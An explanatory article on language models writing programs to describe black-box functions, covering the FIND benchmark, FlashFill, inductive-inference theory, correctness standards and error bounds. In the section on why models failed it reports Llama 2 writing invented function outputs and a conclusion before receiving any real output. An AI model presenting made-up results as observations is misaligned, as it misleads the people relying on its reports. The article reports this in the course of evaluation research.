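# Programs written by language models as descriptions of black-box functions

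## Functions known only by their inputs and outputs

In computing, a black box is a system that people can run without seeing how it works inside. Working out what such a system does is an old problem, and since about 2023 researchers have been using language models to work on it. The model gets a function it can call but not read. It tries inputs, looks at the outputs, and writes a program, usually in Python, that should behave the same way. Much of the interest comes from people who study neural networks, because the parts of a network are easy to run but very hard to interpret.

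The *target function* is the hidden function. The *investigator* is the language model, with any tools around it, that examines the target function and writes the description. A *query* is an input that the investigator chooses and runs through the target function. An *example* is an input paired with the target function's output for it. Some examples come from queries, and others are supplied with the task. A *candidate program* is code that the investigator proposes as a description of the target function, and a *prose description* describes the function in ordinary language ("it reverses the word").

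Chan and Cotterell (2026) define the task formally in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. The target is a function f* from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of possible outputs. In round t, the investigator picks a query x_t from X and learns only the output y_t = f*(x_t). The goal is to find a program that closely approximates f* using as few queries as possible.

A program is a description that anyone can run. It can predict outputs for inputs that nobody has tried yet, so a sceptic can pick new inputs and compare the program's outputs with the target function's. However, a program can crash or run forever, and no general procedure can tell in advance whether it will halt. Chan and Cotterell therefore set a time limit and treat a crash or a timeout as its own kind of output, so that any program gives a definite prediction for every input.

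### One example, two programs

Suppose the investigator's first query is the word 'apple' and the target function returns 'elppb'. The output looks like 'apple' backwards, except that the last letter should be an a. Two short Python programs account for it:

```python
def reverse_then_replace(word):
    return word[::-1].replace("a", "b")

def reverse_then_shift(word):
    backwards = word[::-1]
    return backwards[:-1] + chr(ord(backwards[-1]) + 1)
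```

`reverse_then_replace` and `reverse_then_shift` both start by reversing the word with Python's `[::-1]`, which turns 'apple' into 'elppa'. `reverse_then_replace` then changes every a to b, while `reverse_then_shift` moves only the last letter forward one place in the alphabet. Both return 'elppb', so this example alone can't show which program is right.

The query 'banana' can distinguish the two programs. Reversed, it is 'ananab', which has three a's and ends in a b, so `reverse_then_replace` gives 'bnbnbb' and `reverse_then_shift` gives 'ananac'. If the target function returns 'bnbnbb', the investigator can reject the shifting program, but this doesn't prove the replacing program correct. A program that did the same but also turned every q into a z would pass both tests, since neither word contains a q, and the number of such programs is unlimited.

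The investigator might equally have written the two steps in the other order:

```python
def replace_then_reverse(word):
    return word.replace("a", "b")[::-1]
```

Different code can compute the same function. For example, one program might swap a's for b's and then reverse the string, while another reverses the string first. The swap doesn't depend on the letters' positions, so both programs always give the same output, and no query can distinguish them. Order does matter if the program instead replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the letter first turns 'apple' into 'applf' and then 'flppa', while reversing first gives 'elppa' and then 'elppb'. Chan and Cotterell call the source text an implementation and reserve "program" for the behaviour. In everyday usage, which is looser but easier to follow, two programs can compute one function.

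Writing code also requires decisions that an English description can leave out. For example, "Reverse the word and move the last letter on by one" doesn't specify what to do with 'zebra', which ends in z once reversed. One reader would wrap round to a, and another would call the case undefined. The Python above returns 'arbe{', because a curly bracket follows z in the computer's ordering of characters. The target function may well return something else, but a single query can check this.

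### Neurons and attention heads as target functions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute. A network such as a language model consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron is a mathematical function that produces a number when the network is given a text. Researchers can run the function on any text they like, but they have no source code to read because nobody wrote it. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes AI agents that test anything from single neurons to entire models and then report their findings in words or code.

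Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) observe in *FIND*, a benchmark of functions built for testing investigators, that almost every automated method for interpreting neural networks at the time used black-box description as one step or as the whole procedure. These methods usually produce a prose description. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, gives labels such as "This neuron activates when it encounters faulty code snippets in programming contexts." This label is informative, but it leaves open, for example, whether a missing bracket is enough to activate the neuron, or how strongly the neuron responds to a program that runs but gives the wrong answer. A program standing in for the neuron would have to produce a number in each case, and it is not obvious how to write one, since the idea of faulty code is much easier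 to name than to implement.

Programs have been more practical for attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each word in a text draws on the words around it. A head takes in a sentence and produces a table of weights, one for each pair of tokens (the words or word pieces that the model works with). Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded such tables for four models, showed summaries of them to Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for Python functions that would reproduce the tables from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150 in fees. Claude worked from examples that the researchers had collected rather than choosing its own inputs.

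Programs can be run, unlike prose labels, so Hayes and colleagues then replaced a quarter of the heads in three of the models with their programs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on average by as little as 16%. The rise was small partly because some heads do so little that deleting them barely affects perplexity. In TinyLlama, replacing heads was indistinguishable from deleting them until about a quarter were gone. In the other two models, replacement did better than deletion at every level tested.

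### From inductive inference to FlashFill

In the 1960s, before there was any useful software for the task, E. M. Gold asked when a machine could identify a function from an ever longer list of its inputs and outputs. *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (Schubert, 1974) explains that Gold's machine guesses a program, sees more of the list, guesses again, and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program. Gold proved that this is possible for any class of functions whose programs a machine can list in advance, so long as every program in the class always halts. The machine guesses the first program on the list that fits every example seen so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong program listed before the first correct one, and the guess then stops changing. Gold also proved that no single machine can do this for every function computed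 by an always-halting program. Even when the machine can succeed, the procedure gives it no way to detect that its guesses have settled.

Gold regarded this kind of "black box" identification as a model of inductive thought, and the field that grew around it became known as inductive inference. Angluin and Smith surveyed a good deal of theory and experiment in *Inductive Inference* (1983), but acknowledged that a complete and applicable theory was still a distant goal.

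Working systems appeared in the 1970s, mostly for LISP, a programming language built around lists. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw et al., 1975) presented a system that could infer certain recursive programs from a single input and output. Two years later, Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* described THESYS, which builds a program through a series of transformations. It works out the computation behind each example, then the conditions for choosing between cases, and then a set of recurrence relations equivalent to the finished program. Producing a program from examples alone is now called *programming by example*.

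Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied online help forums for Excel and found that people who needed a small text-handling program most often asked for it by giving examples. The exchanges that followed could take days. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from messy rows. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", but failed on a row with no bracket. The next program looked for the first hyphen and took three characters before it and eight after, but failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The expert then searched for the pattern ???-???-????, with each question mark standing for any character, which satisfied the user. A version that accepted only digits would have worked equally well on that spreadsheet.

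Gulwani's system, FlashFill, replaces the expert. It searches only programs written in a small language designed for the purpose, because searching all possible programs would be far too slow for interactive use. The language's few building blocks are fixed pieces of text, substrings located by the patterns on either side of them, loops, and a switch that treats rows differently depending on their format. Gulwani left some common features out of the pattern notation, such as a way to write "this or that", so that the software could list the matching patterns quickly. The prototype took under a tenth of a second per round on average and typically needed one to four rounds.

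Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, generalised the recipe. The designer picks a family of tasks and builds a language just expressive enough for them. The software then computes the set of programs in that language that fit the examples and ranks them, with simpler and more general programs first. Given a single row that turns "Association of Computing Machinery" into "ACM", their tool wrote a loop that collects the capitals, then filled in the abbreviations for the other rows. When several programs fit, the software can look for a "distinguishing input", one on which the programs behave differently, and ask the user for the right output. 'banana' was a distinguishing input for the two programs above. Microsoft shipped the work as Flash Fill in Excel 2013.

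FlashFill's small language made it fast but also limited what it could do. Language models trained on code removed that limit, since they can propose programs in Python or any other general language. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, describe a column that turns NY into New York, CA into California and AK into Alaska. Their model wrote a lookup table that included states no example had mentioned, such as Alabama. String operations alone could not have supplied those names, which came from what the model had learned about the world.

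Li and Ellis found that language models were poor at inferring programs from inputs and outputs after general training alone, but much better after further training on made-up problems of the same kind. On a set of text-editing problems, their largest model wrote a program that passed every held-out test 82% of the time, compared with 33% for FlashFill. This comparison covers one kind of problem and a model from 2024, and accuracy dropped when the test problems were unlike the training problems.

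FlashFill gets its examples from a user who knows what the program should do. A black-box investigator has to choose which inputs to try, but it can usually try many.

### What the task is not

Most of the code that language models write begins with a request in words. Li and Ellis point out that the request then mostly determines what the program should do, and any input-output pairs serve mainly to weed out bad attempts. A request to sort customers by surname, for example, also covers customers nobody has listed yet. A formal specification provides a stronger guarantee. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a student review of the field, describes systems that derive a sorting program from a logical statement of what sorting is, with a proof that the program meets it. A black box comes with neither a request nor a specification,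 so a program inferred from its inputs and outputs is a guess about every input that hasn't been tried.

The task also differs from reading a network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Some researchers turn networks into programs that way. Hayes and colleagues mention work that converts specially built transformers into readable code, and other work that extracts finite state machines (simple step-by-step devices with a fixed set of states) from trained networks. The same object can often be studied by either method. Some of the target functions in FIND are small trained networks, which Schwettmann and colleagues chose to treat as black boxes, while noting that another set-up could allow their internals to be examined.

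Seeing only a function's inputs and outputs limits what an investigator can learn about it. Schwettmann and colleagues cite a small transformer that earlier researchers had analyzed and found to do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, using trigonometry. An investigator limited to queries would presumably write one line of Python with a remainder operator. That line could give the right output for every input without showing that the transformer uses trigonometry. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with `reverse_then_replace` and `replace_then_reverse`. An investigator that has settled on one of them may know exactly what the target function returns but not which step it performs first.

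## The FIND benchmark: numeric, string and neuron-like functions

Descriptions of real neurons are hard to grade because nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this problem by writing functions whose behaviour they knew. Their 2023 benchmark, FIND (Function INterpretation and Description), contains 2,275 of these functions, each in a separate Python file. Earlier tests of automated description were much smaller. One used 19 artificial neuron puzzles and another used 54 topics.

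FIND has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model.

### Numeric functions

Most of the numeric functions start from a standard formula, such as a straight line, a sine wave, a square root or 1/x. Some use formulas from inside neural networks, such as max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The constants are chosen at random, including a whole-number multiplier and offset, both between -30 and 30.

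About 15% of the numeric functions add or multiply two simpler ones. For example:

```
f(x) = (-4.5x^4 - 0.7x^3 - 2.6x^2 + 0.4x + 3.9) * (-25.3 r(x) + 5.2)
```

Here r(x) is x for positive inputs and 0.3x otherwise. Schwettmann and colleagues limited the complexity of these combinations by allowing only nine simple kinds of function in them, but this one still has eight constants.

Another 15% have *noise*, or random error in the outputs the investigator sees, so running the same input twice can give different answers. The error follows a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution, and part of the challenge is to tell which.

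A further 15% have a *local exception*, a part of the input range where the function departs from its general rule. FIND calls this domain corruption. The generator picks an interval, either 5 to 20 units long or running from some point to infinity, and replaces the formula's values there with nearly constant ones close to the function's average. In some functions it replaces the values outside the interval instead, so the formula may hold only on a short stretch.

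The last 15% of the numeric functions are small neural networks. Schwettmann and colleagues trained each one to approximate a formula, using 10,000 points between -100 and 100. These functions are the closest in the numeric set to a real interpretability problem, because the file contains learned weights and no formula. But scoring covers the range from -128 to 128, so about a fifth of it lies outside the training data. The network's outputs may differ from the formula's there, and an investigator that recognised the formula could lose marks as a result.

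### String functions

Of the 1,000 string functions, 300 perform a single operation, such as reversing a word, capitalising it, replacing one letter with another or adding text to it. A few operations come from Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's project on analogies between letter strings, in which a typical puzzle changes abc to abd.

The other 700 functions apply one operation to the output of another. The function that turned 'apple' into 'elppb' in the opening example is one of FIND's illustrations. The generator leaves out pairs of operations that cancel out, such as reversing a word twice.

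### Simulated neurons and factual relations

The remaining functions work on the meanings of words, so Schwettmann and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to produce the outputs.

A *simulated neuron* takes a word and scores how strongly it relates to a hidden concept. If the concept is plants and botany, 'garden' and 'tree' should score high and 'car' should score low. For each word, the script instructs Vicuna to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function then returns p1/(p0 + p1), where p1 and p0 are Vicuna's probabilities for answering 1 and 0. There are 140 simulated neurons with one concept and 60 with two. Those with two respond to words related to either concept, as some real neurons do.

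People chose ten related words for each of the 140 concepts, and Vicuna gave these an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words from other concepts. Some concepts had much weaker results. Words related to hiking scored only 0.384, and those related to proteins 0.399. For the abstract concept "the relationship of an element to its class", unrelated words scored 0.708. An investigator could describe quite accurately what the function for one of these concepts does and still fail to name the concept on its label.

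The other 75 functions look up facts, such as the capital of a country, the colour of a gemstone or the length of a river. They cover 25 relations, each of which appears once in full and twice with a local exception. One version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and another does so for countries in South America. Vicuna got 91.2% of the facts right on average, so the investigator will sometimes see a wrong answer that isn't part of any rule.

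### Instructions to the investigator

The investigator starts each session with a page of instructions and one command, which runs the hidden function on any inputs of its choice, several at a time. For numeric functions, the instructions warn that the output could be noisy and that the function may combine several operations and may behave differently in some interval. They recommend trying a wide range of values and ask for a "good simple description" that explains most of the behaviour. The investigator decides when to stop querying and write its answer.

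The required answer depends on the family:

| Family | Functions | Prose description | Part of the domain that behaves differently | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| String | 1,000 | yes | no | yes |
| Simulated neurons | 200 | yes | no | no |
| Factual relations | 75 | yes | yes | no |

FIND tests program-writing only on its numeric and string functions. For the neuron-like functions, which are closest to what interpretability researchers study, it evaluates only prose descriptions.

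The single command could only run the hidden function, so the investigator could not run its own candidate program or fit constants by computer. It had to work out a number like -25.3 from the outputs by reasoning alone.

### How FIND scores a program

For numeric functions the score is the *normalized mean-squared error* (NMSE). If f is the target function and g is the candidate program, then

```
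NMSE = average of (f(x) - g(x))^2  /  average of f(x)^2
```

where both averages cover inputs from -128 to 128. A perfect program has an NMSE of 0, and a program that always returns zero has an NMSE of 1. Schwettmann and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as a success. This allows a typical error of up to about 32% of the function's typical size (the square root of 0.1).

Other researchers often divide by a different quantity. *Beyond Equation Search* (2026), for example, uses the variance of the target's outputs, which measures how much they spread around their average. The choice matters when a function has a large offset. Suppose the target is 30 + sin(x) and the candidate program always returns 30, missing the sine wave completely. Its squared error averages about 0.5, while the square of the target averages about 900, so its NMSE in FIND is roughly 0.0006 and it passes easily. Dividing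 by the variance instead gives a score of about 1, the same as for any program that always returns the target's average.

FIND's version of NMSE also gives little weight to errors where a steep function's values are small. The product shown earlier reaches trillions near x = 128, so a program that returned zero for every input between -10 and 10 but was right everywhere else would have an NMSE of less than a billionth.

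The rule for strings is much stricter. The program has to reproduce the target function's output exactly on ten test strings. A single wrong character makes an output wrong, even though the investigator's instructions ask for a description of most of the behaviour. The paper doesn't make clear whether a program that gets nine of the ten strings right fails or scores 90%, so the string scores are harder to interpret than the numeric ones.

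### How FIND scores prose

A judge model tests whether a prose description helps it recognise the function. The judge reads the investigator's description and three examples, one from the target function and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the example that fits the description. For simulated neurons, it sees three words instead of examples and picks the one that should score high. The judge does this ten times per function, and guessing would score about one third.

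The judge is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this job, partly because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could withdraw it. When given correct descriptions, the judge chose the right example 95.6% of the time for strings, 98.1% for simulated neurons and 99.8% for relations. However, its training data covered the same functions, so it might do less well on new ones. Better evidence comes from three human raters, who did the same task for 25 functions of each neuron-like type, using descriptions by GPT-4. Their scores for individual functions closely matched the judge's in rank order (correlations of 0.90 and 0.89).

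The three-way choice is easier to pass than an exact match. A vague description is often enough to rule out two unrelated examples, and only two of the ten tests for a relation with an exception concern the exception.

### The results of 2023

Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open model. The table gives success rates when the models chose all their own queries. The last column is the average number of times a model called the function and got results back.

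| Model | Numeric, code | String, code | String, prose | Simulated neurons, prose | Relations, prose | Rounds of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 1.4 |

GPT-4 was the best model in every category, but its programs succeeded on only a third of the numeric functions and scored 0.23 on strings. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 on numeric functions and 0.13 on strings, and Llama 2 scored almost nothing. Combined functions were usually harder than single ones. Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but its code alone did clearly worse.

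The prose scores look higher partly because of guessing. If the judge picks at random whenever a description doesn't help, GPT-4's 0.56 on simulated neurons means its descriptions were useful in only about a third of the tests. By the same calculation, Llama 2's descriptions of string functions and simulated neurons were almost never useful.

### Why the models failed

Llama 2 often didn't run the function. In one session printed in the paper, the 13B model wrote the command, made-up outputs and a final description in a single message, before receiving any real output. It had been instructed to analyse only outputs that the function produced. Schwettmann and colleagues tried several versions of the instructions to get Llama 2 to do the task, and this session used the best one.

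The short sessions reflect the same problem. A model that calls the function only once can't use the results to choose better inputs. GPT-4 averaged about four rounds, so it could revise its ideas somewhat. But a round can contain many queries. When the hidden formula was a hyperbolic tangent, GPT-4 tried every whole number from -50 to 50 in a single round.

Even the models that ran the functions tended to search too narrowly. They usually began with simple words like 'apple', 'dog' and 'car'. This works for a concept such as road transport, since 'car' gets a high score, but it fails for arachnids or The New York Times, where every common word scores near zero and the model has no indication of what to try next.

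Schwettmann and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the models ten words, two related to the hidden concept and eight unrelated. In one version the model had to write its description from these words alone, and in another it could then make its own queries. They ran the same experiment on the relations.

| Model | Neurons: own queries | Neurons: ten words only | Neurons: both | Relations: own queries | Relations: ten inputs only | Relations: both |
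|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On simulated neurons, the starting words raised GPT-4 from 0.56 to 0.89 and GPT-3.5 from 0.39 to 0.88, which almost closed the gap between them. GPT-4's own queries added nothing more. This suggests that the difficulty was mostly in finding words that scored high, and that naming the concept was fairly easy once a model had seen two of them. On relations, by contrast, GPT-4 did about equally well with only the starting words or only its own queries, and clearly better with both.

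The starting words revealed a lot about the hidden concept, however, because people who knew the concept had written them. Nobody could do that for a neuron whose concept is unknown. The usual substitute is to run a large collection of texts through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that an investigator could use this search as one of its tools.

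This experiment covered only the neuron-like functions, so it doesn't show whether starting examples would have improved the code scores. They may help less there, because almost any number is an informative input for a sine wave, for example, and the investigator still has to work out the formula and its constants.

### After FIND

There appears to be no published run of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026. The scores above come from models that are about three years old and could not run their own code, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current investigator could do.

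Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretability. They consider the real test to be whether a method produces actionable insights about actual models, which FIND doesn't measure. But some of the functions seem to test abilities that aren't necessary, since a model might be unable to work out a product of polynomials by hand and still be good at labelling neurons.

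Some later research has moved from black boxes to circuits, which are groups of components inside a network that together perform a task. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) cite FIND as earlier work on black-box functions, but built a new benchmark of 84 circuits to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their agents could look inside the network and alter its components, so their scores aren't comparable with FIND's.

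*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with FIND, describes an agent that used Claude Opus 4.1 to try to reproduce the findings of published circuit analyses. The agent seemed to do well, but there was evidence that Claude had memorised the published answer for at least one task. Memorisation is easier to prevent with artificial functions. FIND's original files have been public since 2023 and may be in a current model's training data, but the code that generated them is also public and can produce new functions with new constants.

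*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) introduces PAU, the closest recent counterpart to FIND, which contains 741 short Python functions taken from existing coding tests. The investigator starts with two examples, makes its own queries and writes a prose description. A judge model rates the description from 1 to 5, and a separate coding model turns it into a program that the researchers run on test inputs. The best investigator, Claude 4 Opus, scored 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. The programs written from its descriptions also matched less than 80% of the outputs for more than 45% of the functions. The coding model caused some of these mismatches, since its programs matched only 73% of outputs on average even when it was given correct descriptions.

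PAU's results show which of the old problems remain, but not how much models have improved since 2023, because its functions are different from FIND's. Ashok and colleagues had an AI agent classify the failures of three of the strongest models, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Invented examples accounted for only 0.7% of the failures. More than 90% came from reasoning errors or too little exploration, often because the model was overconfident and stopped too soon. Most of the models in the study did no better with queries than with the two starting examples alone, and the few that improved gained only a little. Advice from software testing, such as trying boundary values and varying the queries, didn't raise the scores.

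## Exact, approximate and partial correctness

A candidate program can agree with the target function on every input, on most inputs, or only on the inputs tested. FIND uses loose versions of the last two. Its numeric rule accepts a program whose average error is small enough, and its string rule checks only ten strings. Neither rule requires the program to be right on every input, and no rule that a computer can apply to every program could require this.

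### Agreement on every input

The strictest standard requires the candidate program g to return the same output as the target function f for every possible input. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) define success this way in *CodeARC*, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, but point out that nobody can build a perfect test for this standard.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how their code looks. It therefore rules out a procedure that decides, for every program, whether it returns the same outputs as f.

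Take squaring as an example. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. Then for any program A and any input i, someone could write this:

```python
def new_program(n):
    A(i)            # never finishes if A runs forever on i
    return n * n
```

`new_program` squares its input if A eventually stops on i, and otherwise never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker's result on `new_program` to determine whether A stops on i. No general procedure can do that, so the checker can't exist.

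The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that `reverse_then_replace` and `replace_then_reverse` always agree. If a function accepts only the whole numbers from -128 to 128, an investigator can try all 257. Disagreement is much easier to establish than agreement, since one input that gives different outputs is enough.

Rice's theorem applies even to a checker that can read both programs, and an investigator can't read the target function.

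Wei and colleagues settle for a *testing oracle*, a tool that compares a candidate program with the target function and returns an input on which they differ, if it finds one. They checked the first program OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for each function. About 68% of these programs reproduced all ten starting examples, but only 39% passed the oracle's check. Some of that 39% may also be wrong on inputs the oracle didn't try.

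### Agreement on most inputs

A more practical standard lets the program be wrong on a small fraction e of inputs. When there are infinitely many inputs, "a fraction" means nothing until someone specifies an *input distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs are drawn. The error of a program is then

```
error(g) = probability that g(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn at random
```

and the program meets the standard if its error is at most e.

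A program's error can vary greatly with the distribution of inputs. Suppose the target function shifts z to a, while `reverse_then_shift` shifts it to a curly bracket. The two differ only on words that begin with z. The error is 3.8% (one in 26) on random strings of lower-case letters, well under 1% on the words in an English dictionary, and 100% on the words in the dictionary's last few pages.

There is often no obvious distribution to choose. Chan and Cotterell had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, make up inputs that resembled ten examples of each function. To check how much this choice mattered, they rebuilt the inputs from a single example. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 for five of the six models, but for the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 0.34 to 0.28. They also warn that a testing oracle looks for differences on any input, including ones the distribution would almost never produce,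 so a program can have a tiny error and still fail the oracle.

If the outputs of numeric functions have to match exactly, a program with a constant of -25.29999 where the target has -25.3 is wrong on nearly every input. Evaluators usually solve this by setting a tolerance and counting outputs as matching if they are close enough.

### From a test set to an error bound

Agreement on a finite test set is the weakest of these standards and the only one that anyone can check just by running the two functions. Chan and Cotterell varied the size of the test set from 2 to 256 inputs and found that, with small sets, a program often agreed with the target on every test input but was wrong on other inputs.

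However, if the test inputs are random, agreement on all of them limits how large the program's error can be. Chan and Cotterell use a bound of this kind, which they trace to work by Blumer and others in 1987.

A program with error e agrees with the target on one random input with probability 1 - e, and on N independent random inputs with probability (1 - e)^N. This is at most exp(-Ne), so a bad program's chance of passing all N tests shrinks quickly as N grows. A program with an error of 10% has about one chance in 200 of passing 50 tests.

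That would be enough if the investigator had chosen one program before the test. In practice it may consider thousands of programs and keep one that passes, and a few bad ones could pass by luck. The bound accounts for this using the *prior*, how plausible each program is before the test. Let p be a program's prior probability and d the total risk of being misled that the investigator will accept. Each program gets a share of that risk equal to d times p. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most d.

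A bad program's chance of passing is within its share if exp(-Ne) is at most dp. Taking logarithms gives the error at which this happens:

```
e = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / N
```

So with probability at least 1 - d, every program that agrees with the target on all N random inputs has an error no larger than this.

For a program with a prior probability of one in a million, d = 0.05 and N = 256, the sum is

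```
(ln(1,000,000) + ln(20)) / 256 = (13.82 + 3.00) / 256 = 0.066
```

The investigator can be 95% confident that the program is wrong on at most 6.6% of inputs. With 64 test inputs, the number in Chan and Cotterell's main experiments, the limit rises to 26%. With ten, it is 168%, which rules out no error rate. Lowering it to 1% would take 1,682 inputs.

In Chan and Cotterell's method, p is the probability that a language model assigns to the program's text. A program of 20 tokens would have a p of about one in a million if the model gave each token a probability of one half. A program of 100 such tokens would have a limit of 28% with 256 inputs. Long programs therefore need more tests, unless the model assigns their tokens high probabilities.

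The prior can also come from length alone. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give an error bound for functions with two possible outputs, where the learner tries programs from shortest to longest and keeps the first that fits the examples. With 128 possible characters and d = 0.05, 256 examples only limit the error rate to 99% for a 50-character target program. A length-based prior gives a sensible 50-character line of Python the same probability as 50 random characters, whereas a language model can give the sensible line a higher one.

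The guarantee requires the prior to be fixed before anyone draws the test inputs. The inputs must be random, so 256 queries that the investigator chose deliberately don't qualify, and the program must agree with the target function on all of them. Chan and Cotterell save queries by running only a few of the N inputs through the target function and inferring that the program agrees on the rest. Their guarantee holds only when this inference is right. In 34% to 63% of runs, depending on the model, their method selected a wrong program.

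### A wrong program with a passing score

Schwettmann and colleagues print the whole session in which GPT-4 investigated a hyperbolic tangent. The target function was

```
f(x) = -4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x - 5.7)) + 5.2
```

The tanh function rises smoothly from -1 to 1, so f is close to 9.7 for low inputs and close to 0.7 for high ones. Nearly all of the drop happens for inputs between 4 and 8, with the midpoint at 5.7.

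GPT-4 found the two levels in its first round of queries. It then narrowed the drop down to somewhere between -50 and 50 and tried every whole number in that range. The results included 9.69995 at 0, 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. Even so, GPT-4 wrote a program that puts the drop between -6 and 0:

```
g(x) = 9.7                            for x up to -6
g(x) = 9.7 - 9 * ((x + 6) / 6)^2      for x from -6 to 0
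g(x) = 0.7                            for x above 0
```

This program returns 0.7 for all four inputs just mentioned. GPT-4 may have left out a minus sign, since the function's actual drop is centred near 6. GPT-4's prose description has the same mistake and also reports noise in the drop, although the function has none. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is not fully accurate.

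It still counts as a success under FIND's rule. The calculation below is not from the FIND paper and uses only the two formulas. Both averages in the NMSE cover the same range, so dividing the totals gives the same result as dividing the averages.

- Up to -6, the program and the target are practically equal, so the error is zero.
- From -6 to 0, the target is still at 9.7 while the program falls by 9. The squared error is 81((x + 6)/6)^4, which adds up to 81 × 6/5 = 97.2 over the interval.
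- Above 0, the program returns 0.7. If the target dropped suddenly at 5.7, the squared error would be 81 for 5.7 units, or 461.7. The real drop is gradual, which takes off 38.0 and leaves 423.7.

The total is 520.9. The square of the target adds up to 12,601.7 over the same range, almost all of it from the long stretch at 9.7. So

```
NMSE = 520.9 / 12,601.7 = 0.041
```

This is less than half of FIND's limit of 0.1. A program that dropped straight from 9.7 to 0.7 would also pass with the drop anywhere from about -10 to 21.

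The table compares GPT-4's program with a program that makes this jump in the right place, at 5.7.

| Measure | GPT-4's program | Sudden jump at 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| NMSE as in FIND, -128 to 128 | 0.041 | 0.0012 |
| NMSE as in FIND, -20 to 20 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Squared error divided by the variance, -128 to 128 | 0.101 | 0.003 |
| Share of inputs with an error under 10% of the target's value, -128 to 128 | 95.3% | 98.7% |
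| Largest error | 9.0 | 4.5 |

GPT-4's program passes the 0.1 threshold only with some choices of range and error measure. It fails if the range is -20 to 20, because the long flat stretches no longer outweigh the drop. It also narrowly fails if the squared error is divided by the target's variance.

A random test set might not have caught the mistake either. The program is off by more than 0.5 on about 4.5% of the range, so ten random inputs would all miss that part 63% of the time. A test set would need 65 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including one from it. GPT-4 couldn't run its program, but it already had evidence of the mistake, because the program is off by more than 0.5 on 12 of the 101 whole numbers GPT-4 had tried.

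### Good predictions from the wrong formula

GPT-4's program is useful for predicting the output at 50 or at -80, but it gives the wrong location for the switch from high to low, which is most of what there is to know about a function like this. In a neuron, the switch would be the point at which the neuron turns off.

Even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that a program has found the right formula. The program for the sudden jump in the table has an NMSE of 0.0012 but contains no hyperbolic tangent. The same thing happens in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 239 scientific equations and scored predictions and formulas separately. It used GPT-4o to judge whether each formula had the right form, ignoring constants, and these judgments matched those of two of the researchers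 on about 95% of a sample of 130.

On 25 equations from materials science, a method called LLM-SR running on Llama 3.1-8B predicted every test point to within 10% for 22 equations (88%), but it found the right form for only one (4%). The method with the more accurate predictions also didn't always find the right form more often. With GPT-4o-mini, LLM-SR's average error on the same equations was almost 3,000 times smaller than that of a rival method, LaSR, but LaSR found the right form for 28% of them and LLM-SR for 20%.

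The form of a formula matters most outside the range it was fitted to. Shojaee and colleagues found that the methods that got the form right more often also predicted better on inputs from outside that range. The comparison uses averages across methods and models, so the result could partly reflect strong methods being good at both. Still, there is reason to expect a link, because many curves that fit the same data closely can diverge outside its range.

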